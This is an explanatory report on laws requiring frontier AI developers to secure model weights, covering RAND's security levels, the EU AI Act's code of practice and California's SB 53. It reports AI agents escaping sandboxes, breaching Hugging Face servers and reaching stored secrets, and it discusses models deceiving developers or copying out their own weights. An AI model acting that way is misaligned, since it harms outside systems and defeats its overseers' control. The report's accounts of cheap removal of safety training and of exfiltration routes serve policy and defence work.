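# National laws requiring frontier AI developers to secure model weights

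## What model weights are and what a duty to secure them involves

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how an AI model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, usually known as frontier developers, tend to keep them secret. In the last few years, the European Union and several American states have begun requiring these developers to protect their weights, or at least to write a security plan and follow it. Other governments, including China's and the US federal government, apply pressure less directly, through export controls, data security rules, trade secret law or voluntary arrangements.

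What these laws achieve depends on what a theft would consist of, who might attempt one, and how far present defences reach.

### What a thief gets

A frontier model's weights are the product of training, which takes a great deal of computing power, data and expertise. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs far less. RAND put the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), so the money spent training GPT-4 would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output. To run a stolen model, a thief needs only the weights, hardware and the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights are arranged. RAND thought an attacker might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

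Weights are also a single digital object. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with a developer's know-how, which is scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and some of which can leak in a brief conversation. Weights can take up terabytes, far more than anyone could memorize. The file is slow to move and comparatively easy to monitor, and most people who work with a model never need to read all of it. This is much of why weights, unlike know-how, seem workable to regulate.

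A developer normally sells access to a model that runs on its own servers, where it can screen requests, keep logs and close accounts. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without any of these controls. The stolen model will still have been trained to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever holds the weights can train that behavior away. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes experiments that did this: Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues needed only about a hundred training examples for a similar result. Llama 2 is an old model, so the exact cost may differ for newer ones. Zhan and colleagues also stripped the protections from a closed model without stealing it, by using its developer's own fine-tuning service. However, a developer can shut down a fine-tuning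 account but cannot recall a copied file.

A stolen copy of the weights will run on suitable hardware in any country. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, point out that a thief could remove the safeguards and pass the model on to others. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from around the middle of 2026, gives faster cyberattacks and new pandemics as the severe cases. Suppose a criminal group steals weights from a company in California and uses them against a hospital network in Portugal. The hospital never dealt with the company and had no say in how California regulated it. Gekker and colleagues add that a theft could erase a country's technological lead over other states and make an AI race worse.

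The company has commercial reasons to guard the file, but they reflect only its own potential losses and not the hospital's. Other dangerous industries have had the same problem. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American security regimes in fields like nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that the overseers had set them up because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards.

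The case for securing weights is weaker where a comparable model is already free to download. Some developers publish their weights, and RAND excludes these "open-weight" models from its analysis because guarding one copy of a public file has no value. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. A security law can therefore require a company to spend money protecting weights that it is free to publish later.

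### How weights get out, and whether they have

Copying weights out of the developer's control without authorisation is called exfiltration. RAND lists 38 methods for doing this in nine categories, from guessed passwords to armed break-ins, and finds real-world precedents for the vast majority of them.

Insiders as well as outside intruders may steal model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts who disagreed about much else but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. An insider may be disgruntled, bribed or threatened, or may have taken the job in order to steal. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in a company conference room (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). The charge is still an allegation, and OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had taken weights.

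Attackers can also get in through suppliers. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, suffered two breaches that same month, the second through a cloud provider that hosted its research machines. According to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), the attackers in the second breach reached "datasets and other AI-related data". That phrase could include weights, but it doesn't establish that any were taken.

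Weights can also leak by accident, for instance through a wrong setting or a forgotten copy on a less secure machine. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several recent lapses at Anthropic, though none involved weights. In March 2026 a misconfigured publishing system revealed the existence of the company's Mythos Preview model early, and later that month the source code of its Claude Code application became public by mistake. In April an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview. Such access is a serious breach, but it did not give the group a copy of the weights.

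The newest possibility is that a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a distinct form of insider threat and notes that defences against it overlap substantially with defences against foreign states. The possibility has seemed more plausible since July 2026, when OpenAI acknowledged that one of its models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets (International Business Times, *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules*, 2026). This is still some way short of a model copying out its own weights.

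These routes are largely independent, which makes a legal standard hard to draft. For example, excellent network security does not stop someone from bribing an engineer to steal the weights.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the second *International AI Safety Report* that they knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two: a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023, and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. The two statements are compatible if a leak is not a theft, and that distinction may matter a good deal under some statutes. None of the 2026 incidents described here is a confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights, though the Fireworks incident is the least clear.

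Model weights could be stolen without the public learning of it. RAND observes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public. A company that discovers a theft may also have no duty to disclose it.

Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which copies abilities without taking the original weights. News reports often confuse it with weight theft. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a warning from US agencies that six China-based firms had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale. RAND includes distillation among its 38 methods because its scope extends to mimicry. A law that addresses only access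 to weights would probably not cover distillation.

### RAND's five security levels

Whether model weights are secure depends on who might try to steal them. The field commonly uses RAND's scale, which grades a developer's protection by the strongest attacker it could probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker the developer could probably stop | Examples of what the level adds |
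|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login; best-effort encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights only on servers, never on local devices; guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
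| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights; eight independent layers |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The gap between SL4 and SL5 is wider than the numbering suggests. Top states can mount an SL4 attack more than a hundred times a year, whereas SL5 concerns the handful of operations that such a state cares about most. Thiergart and colleagues describe an SL5 operation as the equivalent of a thousand people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge and a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND is also more cautious about SL5. It says that systems at the lower levels can "likely thwart" their attackers, but that one could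 only plausibly claim this of an SL5 system.

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top state operation. A legislature could therefore write something like SL2 into law without much technical controversy, but doing the same with SL4 would mean taking a side in an unsettled dispute.

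According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, none of the leading companies met SL3 in September 2024. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at broadly SL3 by mid-2026, with a few SL4 measures. Anthropic, for example, permits only approved programs to run and limits outgoing data, though it enforces the limit in the network, whereas SL4 requires hardware enforcement. Both placements are one author's judgement, not an audit. The 2026 essay also describes Anthropic's recent lapses as signs of a low baseline, which is hard to reconcile with SL3, since that level requires suppliers to be as secure as the company itself. If the 2026 estimate is right, the leading developers can probably hold off criminals and disgruntled staff but not a determined intelligence service.

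No company has achieved SL5 yet, so none could comply with a law that required it immediately. In 2024, RAND judged it not yet attainable and thought that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators, published a first draft standard in March 2026 and wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft keeps the weights in enclaves inside a network with no outside connections, and physically caps the rate at which data can leave the enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites. They urge companies to start early because buildings and chips cannot be retrofitted at short notice.

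### Why a national statute might matter abroad

International law is relevant because the victims of a theft may live in other countries. States have a duty of due diligence, which means making reasonable efforts to prevent harm to other states from their territory. This is a duty of conduct, so a state does not breach it merely because a theft succeeded. No treaty or court has spelled out what reasonable effort means for model weights. Customary international law, which is unwritten but binds states, forms from general practice that states accept as law. This acceptance, called opinio juris, is the belief that international law requires or permits the practice. If the states that host frontier developers all came to require much the same protection, their statutes could serve as evidence of what a diligent state does. But a legislature may pass such a law purely to protect its own industry,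 in which case the law is practice without opinio juris.

### Six questions for each law

Any such argument depends on how alike the statutes are, and general words like "cybersecurity" can hide large differences. Six questions reveal these differences. The questions overlap with the elements that Mitch and colleagues found critical in the seven American regimes they studied: an institution with authority and expertise, security requirements, verification and enforcement. Companies' adoption of security measures had more gaps where one of these elements was weak.

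1. **Whom does the law cover?** Laws usually pick out frontier developers by the computing used in training, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The EU's line is 10^25 and California's is 10^26, so a model can fall under one law and not the other. Training compute is a stand-in for danger, useful because a government can know it before anyone has tested the model. A firm that only hosts other people's models may fall outside such a definition altogether.
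2. **What must the company protect?** A law may name the weights, or speak more broadly of models, data or secrets. It may or may not reach models that a company uses internally and never releases, which *Closing the AI Security Gap* regards as likely the most dangerous ones.
3. **Against whom?** The same company can be well defended against a criminal gang and badly exposed to a foreign intelligence service. A duty of "adequate" protection is hard to apply until somebody names the attacker.
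4. **Who sets the standard?** Under a self-authored standard, the law tells the company to write its own security rules and then follow them. Under a prescribed standard, a public authority decides the content. Whether anyone outside the company checks the result belongs here as well.
5. **Whom must the company tell of a breach, and how soon?** A regulator, the police and the public are all possible answers. People abroad cannot prepare for the misuse of a model if they never hear that someone has stolen it.
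6. **What is the penalty, and for what?** A fine for having weak security is a different thing from a fine for departing from one's own published plan, since a company with a feeble plan can follow it to the letter.

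## The European Union: a cybersecurity duty and a code of practice

The European Union regulates the security of model weights through one clause in its AI Act, the general AI law it adopted in 2024. Article 55(1)(d), which Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reprints, requires the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. The clause does not mention weights, specify which attackers to protect against, or define "adequate". Most of the practical detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote for companies that want an agreed way to comply.

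### Which models the duty covers

Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm from frontier capabilities. Under Article 51 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. A company whose model passes this threshold must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

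*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. A company that trains a model in Texas and sells access to it in Spain therefore has a duty under EU law to protect the model's weights, even if they never leave Texas.

The Act's recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, guide its interpretation but create no duties of their own. The European Commission's *Recital 115* page lists accidental leakage as well as unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft as risks to protect against, and it suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets".

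### The company names its attacker

The Commission released the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is the part that concerns weights, and it sets out ten commitments. Georgetown University's CSET called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Under Commitment 6, which covers security, a company that signs promises enough protection to keep the risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft at an acceptable level.

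Under Measure 6.1, the company starts by writing a Security Goal, which identifies the attackers that its defences should stop. The goal must include insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary defines the second group as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, and who already have major hacking infrastructure but no foothold inside the company. Insiders include disgruntled staff, infiltrators and the model itself, and the definition also covers accidental leaks. Together, these threats are very close to the attacker in RAND's SL3.

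Foreign intelligence services are less clearly included. The goal must also cover "other expected threat actors", given what the company's models can do now and will probably be able to do soon. One could reasonably argue that every frontier developer should expect a foreign state to try to steal its weights. However, the company makes that judgement first, and it has a reason to leave states out, because its defences must meet the goal it sets and a more ambitious goal is harder to meet.

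*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, March 2025) appears to have set RAND's SL3, or an equivalent, as the minimum security level. The final text cites the RAND report only as an example of guidance against which a company should compare its own measures. The drafters had already written in March that they wanted to avoid unnecessary proxy metrics and to refer to sources that could change with the technology, which may explain why the fixed level was dropped. The final code's detailed definition of the non-state attacker serves much of the same purpose as the SL3 label would have, but the code does not oblige anyone to follow the lists of required measures that come with RAND's levels.

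### The security measures

Measure 6.2 requires the company to implement defences that meet its Security Goal, including those in the code's Appendix 4. Each entry there pairs an objective with a method. One objective is to account for every stored copy of the weights, and the method is a secure internal register of all the devices and locations that hold one. A company can replace a method that doesn't suit its systems, but it still has to achieve the objective.

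The register is a modest requirement, but much of the other security work depends on it because a company cannot protect copies it has lost track of. It must cover copies on rented cloud machines as well as on the company's own. Devices that hold weights should also raise an alert if anyone copies the weights to a machine the company does not manage.

The appendix says weights should stay encrypted in storage and in transit, with at least 256-bit security and with the keys in a dedicated security chip. A computer must decrypt the weights to run the model, which can leave them exposed. To reduce this risk, the decrypted weights may go only into temporary memory, and the company should use confidential computing "as appropriate". With confidential computing, the processor keeps the weights in a sealed area that other software on the machine cannot read, even if a thief has taken over the rest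 of the machine. The processor can also prove to an outside party that the sealed area is running the expected code.

Other measures limit which people and software can reach the weights. The company should authorise only those that need access, and review their permissions at least every six months. A security team or an automated tool should inspect any software that accesses the weights. The appendix also suggests limiting the rate of output. Because the file is so large, this could make a theft take long enough for somebody to notice it.

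To guard against insiders, the code calls for background checks on employees and contractors who might obtain access, training in recognising suspicious behaviour, and periodic integrity tests of staff. To keep a model from copying itself out, it calls for sandboxes, which are isolated environments where the model can run code without reaching other systems. The agent behind the Hugging Face breach had broken out of a testing environment, so the quality of the sandbox evidently matters, but the code does not set a standard for it.

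The appendix is less strict about outside review. It calls for regular independent security reviews "as appropriate", and gives the objective as outside validation "if internal expertise is inadequate". A company with a strong security team can plausibly say that its expertise is adequate. The same part of the appendix calls for frequent red-teaming, in which testers attack the company's systems, but the testers can be employees.

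Overall, the appendix seems to match SL3 or a little below. It omits the hardware limits on outgoing data that RAND places at SL4 and the isolated networks it places at SL5. A company whose Security Goal included defending against a foreign intelligence service would need measures well beyond the appendix, which the code does not specify. Companies may also add defences in stages as a model grows more capable, so the weights can have lighter protection early in training.

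### What the regulator sees

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, checks compliance. A signatory must give the office a report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must describe the Security Goal, every security measure, how the measures meet the goal, and why the company replaced any of the listed methods. The signatory must also pass on any available reports from independent security reviewers. The office receives the signatory's report without redactions unless a national security law requires them, as might happen if a US developer works with classified information. The public gets at most a summary, and only if one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

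Companies therefore write part of the EU standard themselves. The code fixes the security objectives, but each company chooses which attackers to defend against, above a fixed minimum, and can choose its own methods. The arrangement depends heavily on officials who can judge a security report. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the office has more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That is a serious team, though it has many other duties under the Act.

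### Two limits on the commitment

A model above the 10^25 threshold is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

This exemption grows without any decision by a European authority. Whenever a developer anywhere publishes a stronger open-weight model, the closed models it surpasses are no longer covered by the commitment. Samwald and colleagues also do not say how to compare two models when one is better at programming and the other at biology. Signatories have agreed to interpret the code in light of its purpose of reducing systemic risk, so a closed model with a clear lead in one dangerous field should probably remain covered.

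The commitment also ends for a model once its weights are available for public download or the company has securely deleted them. The wording does not specify who must publish the weights. Taken literally, it would release a company from its duty after a thief posted them online, and would also exempt any weaker closed models. Little would be left to protect in the stolen model, but exempting the others seems perverse.

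However, a company cannot easily escape the duty by publishing the weights. Commitment 4 allows a company to release a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable, and the code suggests withholding the weights at first as one safety measure. Both limits appear in the code but not in Article 55, so a company that has not signed the code cannot simply rely on them.

### Models that are not on the market

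It is unclear how far the Act applies to unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model, included in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Zhang Ying's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (虎嗅网, 2026) points out that the Act also defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and placing on the market as first supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU. Under these definitions, the security duty seems to begin only at release.

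The Commission disagrees. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Both the Act and the code support this reading. Article 55(1)(b) requires companies to address risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Commission's *Recital 114* page calls for model evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", which would be impossible if the obligations began only afterwards. The code's timetable is based on a company notifying the Commission of a model before releasing it.

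For a model that the company eventually sells in the EU, the Commission probably has the better argument. A thief can take the weights at any time from early training onwards, so a duty that began at release would miss much of the danger. Recital 115 refers to protection "along the entire model lifecycle", although it adds "if appropriate".

It is harder to argue that the Act covers a model that a company trains, uses internally and never offers to anyone in Europe. Such a model has not been on the market, and the definitions that Zhang relies on have no obvious exception for heavy internal use, although one could argue that a model that writes a company's software every day has gone beyond research and prototyping. Signatories to the code accept that they should manage risks during development, but the code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions wherever the two conflict. If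 the Act does not count an internal model as a general-purpose model, the code probably doesn't cover it either.

Recent incidents have made this a practical dispute. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report required by the Act about a May 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Commission evidently thinks that the Act applies to at least some testing. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation built around placing products on the market. No court has yet settled the question.

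### Five days to report a theft

Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and Measure 9.3 of the code sets deadlines. A signatory must send the AI Office an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights, within five days of becoming aware of its model's involvement. It must also report if it suspects such a breach with reasonable likelihood. The deadline is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death.

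The code defines exfiltration broadly, covering access to weights in secure storage as well as their transfer, whether by an outsider or by the model itself. An intruder who opened the file but failed to copy it would therefore trigger the duty to report. The first report has to describe what happened, which model was involved and what the company intends to do. The company then has to send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

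The five days begin when the company becomes aware of the incident, so the rule does little about thefts that go unnoticed. The report goes to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities in the EU. Measure 9.3 does not require the company to warn the public or governments elsewhere.

### Signatories and everyone else

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, as Soares notes. The list of signatories that the European Commission (2025) published that August also included Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant to weights. Meta publicly refused to sign.

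A company that does not sign the code of practice still has the duty in Article 55. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. In practice, the company would have to persuade officials that its own security programme is adequate, without an agreed method for doing so, and officials could easily compare the programme with the code's objectives.

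Signing does not guarantee compliance, either, and the code is expressly not conclusive evidence of it. Only a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU's recognised standards bodies write at the Commission's request, creates a legal presumption that a company has met the obligations it covers. In March 2025, the code's drafters described it as a possible bridge until such a standard exists, and it still seems to be serving that purpose. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler's December 2026 analysis, describes companies' choice as signing the code or complying with its chapters in another way, and does not mention a standard as an option.

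### Enforcement since August 2026

The obligations have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

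The fine is for breaching the Act, and a theft does not prove a breach. A company that lost its weights to an exceptionally capable attacker could still argue that its protection had been adequate. The Commission could also, in principle, fine a company for poor security before any theft. Both cases would depend on the meaning of "adequate", which no published decision has yet interpreted for model weights.

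The EU amended the AI Act shortly before these powers began, through a package known as the digital omnibus. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, gave final approval on 29 June 2026. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) adds that the package banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. Neither change affects the duty to secure general-purpose models, and the Commission's powers over those models took effect on schedule.

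The Commission used the powers within weeks, in the EU's first enforcement step under these rules. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how companies protected their models and physical infrastructure, to stop humans or AI from stealing a model.

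Accounts differ on how many companies received security questions. Borak (2026) reported that more than 30 companies had received requests about safety, security and training. Euractiv linked that figure to copyright questions and reported that the security questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Mätzler's account fits Euractiv's, since he describes additional questions under Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said the Commission had left out some companies because it was already in close contact with them.

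By October the focus had moved to particular incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests concerned the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organisations. In both cases a model attacked someone else's systems, and nobody took the developer's weights. The incidents are still relevant to weight security because a model that can escape a sandbox may also be able to copy its own weights out.

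The Commission has also threatened stronger measures. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. A company would then lose its European customers, which is a strong incentive to invest in security beforehand. These measures would do little about weights that someone had already stolen, and the Commission cannot withdraw a model that was never on the market.

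As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not yet fined anyone over weight security or ordered a particular improvement. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called the requests "a necessary first step" but argued that they could not enforce the Act by themselves. Four months is a short time for a regulator to question a company, evaluate its answers and reach a decision that could survive in court. Until the Commission reaches a decision, companies can judge how much security the EU will accept only from the code and the AI Office's private reactions to their reports.

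## California: a duty to write and follow a security plan

California nearly set a general security standard for frontier models before it settled on requiring companies to write their own security plans. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to the National Law Review, the bill would have required developers to have "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification in place before training a covered model.

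The bill also referred to "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for patient, well-resourced attackers who often work for a state. *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors* called this the bill's biggest flaw. On RAND's scale, stopping most operations by leading state agencies requires SL4 or SL5, and no leading company had reached even SL3 at the time. However, the word "reasonable" would probably have protected a company that made a serious effort and still lost its weights to a foreign intelligence service. Courts would have had to decide how much effort was enough.

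Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in late September 2024. Eight of California's members of Congress had written to him calling its concerns "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Newsom argued that regulating only the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security". That objection was to the bill's coverage, not its cybersecurity clause. Yet the law he signed a year later still covers only the largest models and omits the cybersecurity standard.

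Between SB 1047 and SB 53, Newsom convened a group of experts. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would design and disclose their own safety practices and the state would have some way to check them. Wiener based SB 53 on this advice. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". SB 53 drops SB 1047's proposed requirements for annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

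### Which developers and which weights

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold, so the law can apply well before there is a finished model to steal.

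The security duty applies only to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded laboratory that has trained a leading model but sells very little therefore has no duty to write a security plan, although its weights, if stolen, could be just as dangerous as an established company's.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework that describes how the developer approaches ten matters. Most of them concern catastrophic risk, which broadly means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The developer must explain, for example, how it tests for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its models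 internally. The seventh matter is how it secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

California's requirement is more specific than the EU's Article 55, which does not mention weights. California's covers both insiders and outsiders but, unlike SB 1047, does not mention sophisticated attackers.

The law does not define "unreleased", but weights probably remain unreleased until the developer lets other people have them. The word describes the weights, and the law uses a different word, "deploy", for making a model available to customers. On this reading, the clause covers a model that the public can use only through the company's servers, but not open-weight models. If "unreleased" instead meant that a model was not yet on sale, a company could stop describing how it protects the model on launch day, just as the model became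 well known.

On either reading, the clause covers a model that a company uses internally and never sells. This follows from the plain wording of the California law, whereas the European Commission has to argue for the same result from a law about placing products on the market.

### How a company's own words become binding

SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. The company must describe its security practices, but the law does not require them to be reasonable or adequate. The framework must also explain how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, but the law does not require the company to follow any particular standard.

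The law requires a company to comply with its own framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework that nobody can copy weights without a second employee's approval, and an engineer then copies them alone because nobody had switched the control on. The company has broken the law, even though no statute required two-person approval. If the company promises only "controls appropriate to the risk", the Attorney General would have to prove that the controls were inappropriate, which is much harder. A company that promises only weak security meets the requirement as long as it keeps those promises.

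A large developer also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it implements its framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. This rule is useful for weight security because outsiders can rarely inspect a company's systems, and it prohibits a company from advertising protections it knows it doesn't have.

Together these rules give companies a reason to be vague, because breaking a precise promise violates the law, while leaving it out carries no penalty under the statute. A company may also weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, though customers, journalists and rivals may notice it, which is some deterrent.

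Companies may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Some redaction is sensible because details of a company's defences would help a thief. The company must describe the character of each redaction, justify it as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years, but it does not have to send that text to the state. The EU's AI Office generally receives a full security report from each company that signed the code of practice, whereas California officials initially see only the redacted document available to everyone and have to investigate if they want more.

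The Attorney General might learn of a violation from an employee. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report violations to the Attorney General, but only if those employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A security engineer, for example, could report that the company was ignoring its own framework. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed the protected group. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees.

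Supporters of the approach think a detailed standard would soon be obsolete. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. This argument seems fair for the higher security levels but less persuasive for basic measures like multifactor login, which are well established.

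Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that agencies should be able to set standards, including minimum safety measures, and hold companies to them. California's Department of Technology will review SB 53 each year from 2027 and recommend changes to the definitions of who and what the law covers, but it cannot add a security requirement.

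### When a theft is reportable

Frontier developers of any size must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines four kinds:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
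- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour.

So a theft of weights does not count as an incident under the clause on weights unless somebody is hurt. Suppose a spy copies a model from a server in San Francisco in March, and the company finds out a week later. That clause does not require the company to tell the state. In September somebody uses the model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The theft now qualifies, and the company must report it within 15 days of discovering the incident. But the company must first learn that the attackers used its model, which they have no reason to disclose, and any report would come too late for a warning to help the hospital.

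The other three clauses add little. The definition of catastrophic risk requires the model to be doing something, such as helping to create a weapon or evading its developer's control, and a model does nothing when a person copies its weights. Copying them would therefore not qualify even if they were worth more than $1 billion, although the law counts intangible property. The law also excludes losses in the value of a company's shares.

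If nobody is hurt, a model that deceived its developer and copied out its own weights could trigger the deception clause, but a foreign agent who took the same file would not trigger any clause. The agent's theft is arguably more urgent, because the agent already has a plan for the model.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions, in the state's Labor Code, have their own, broader definition of a critical safety incident. It includes theft of weights that results in "damage to, or loss of, property" as well as death or injury. That definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it does not require the company to report anything. SB 1047's definition of a safety incident was broader still. According to Inside Global Tech, it included theft or escape of weights that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if the harm had not happened.

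Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that model theft should be reportable even without harm. They point out that reports are meant to help officials judge how dangerous an event was, so requiring proof of danger first makes little sense. The EU's code of practice is much closer to what they want, since it gives signatories five days to report even a suspected breach.

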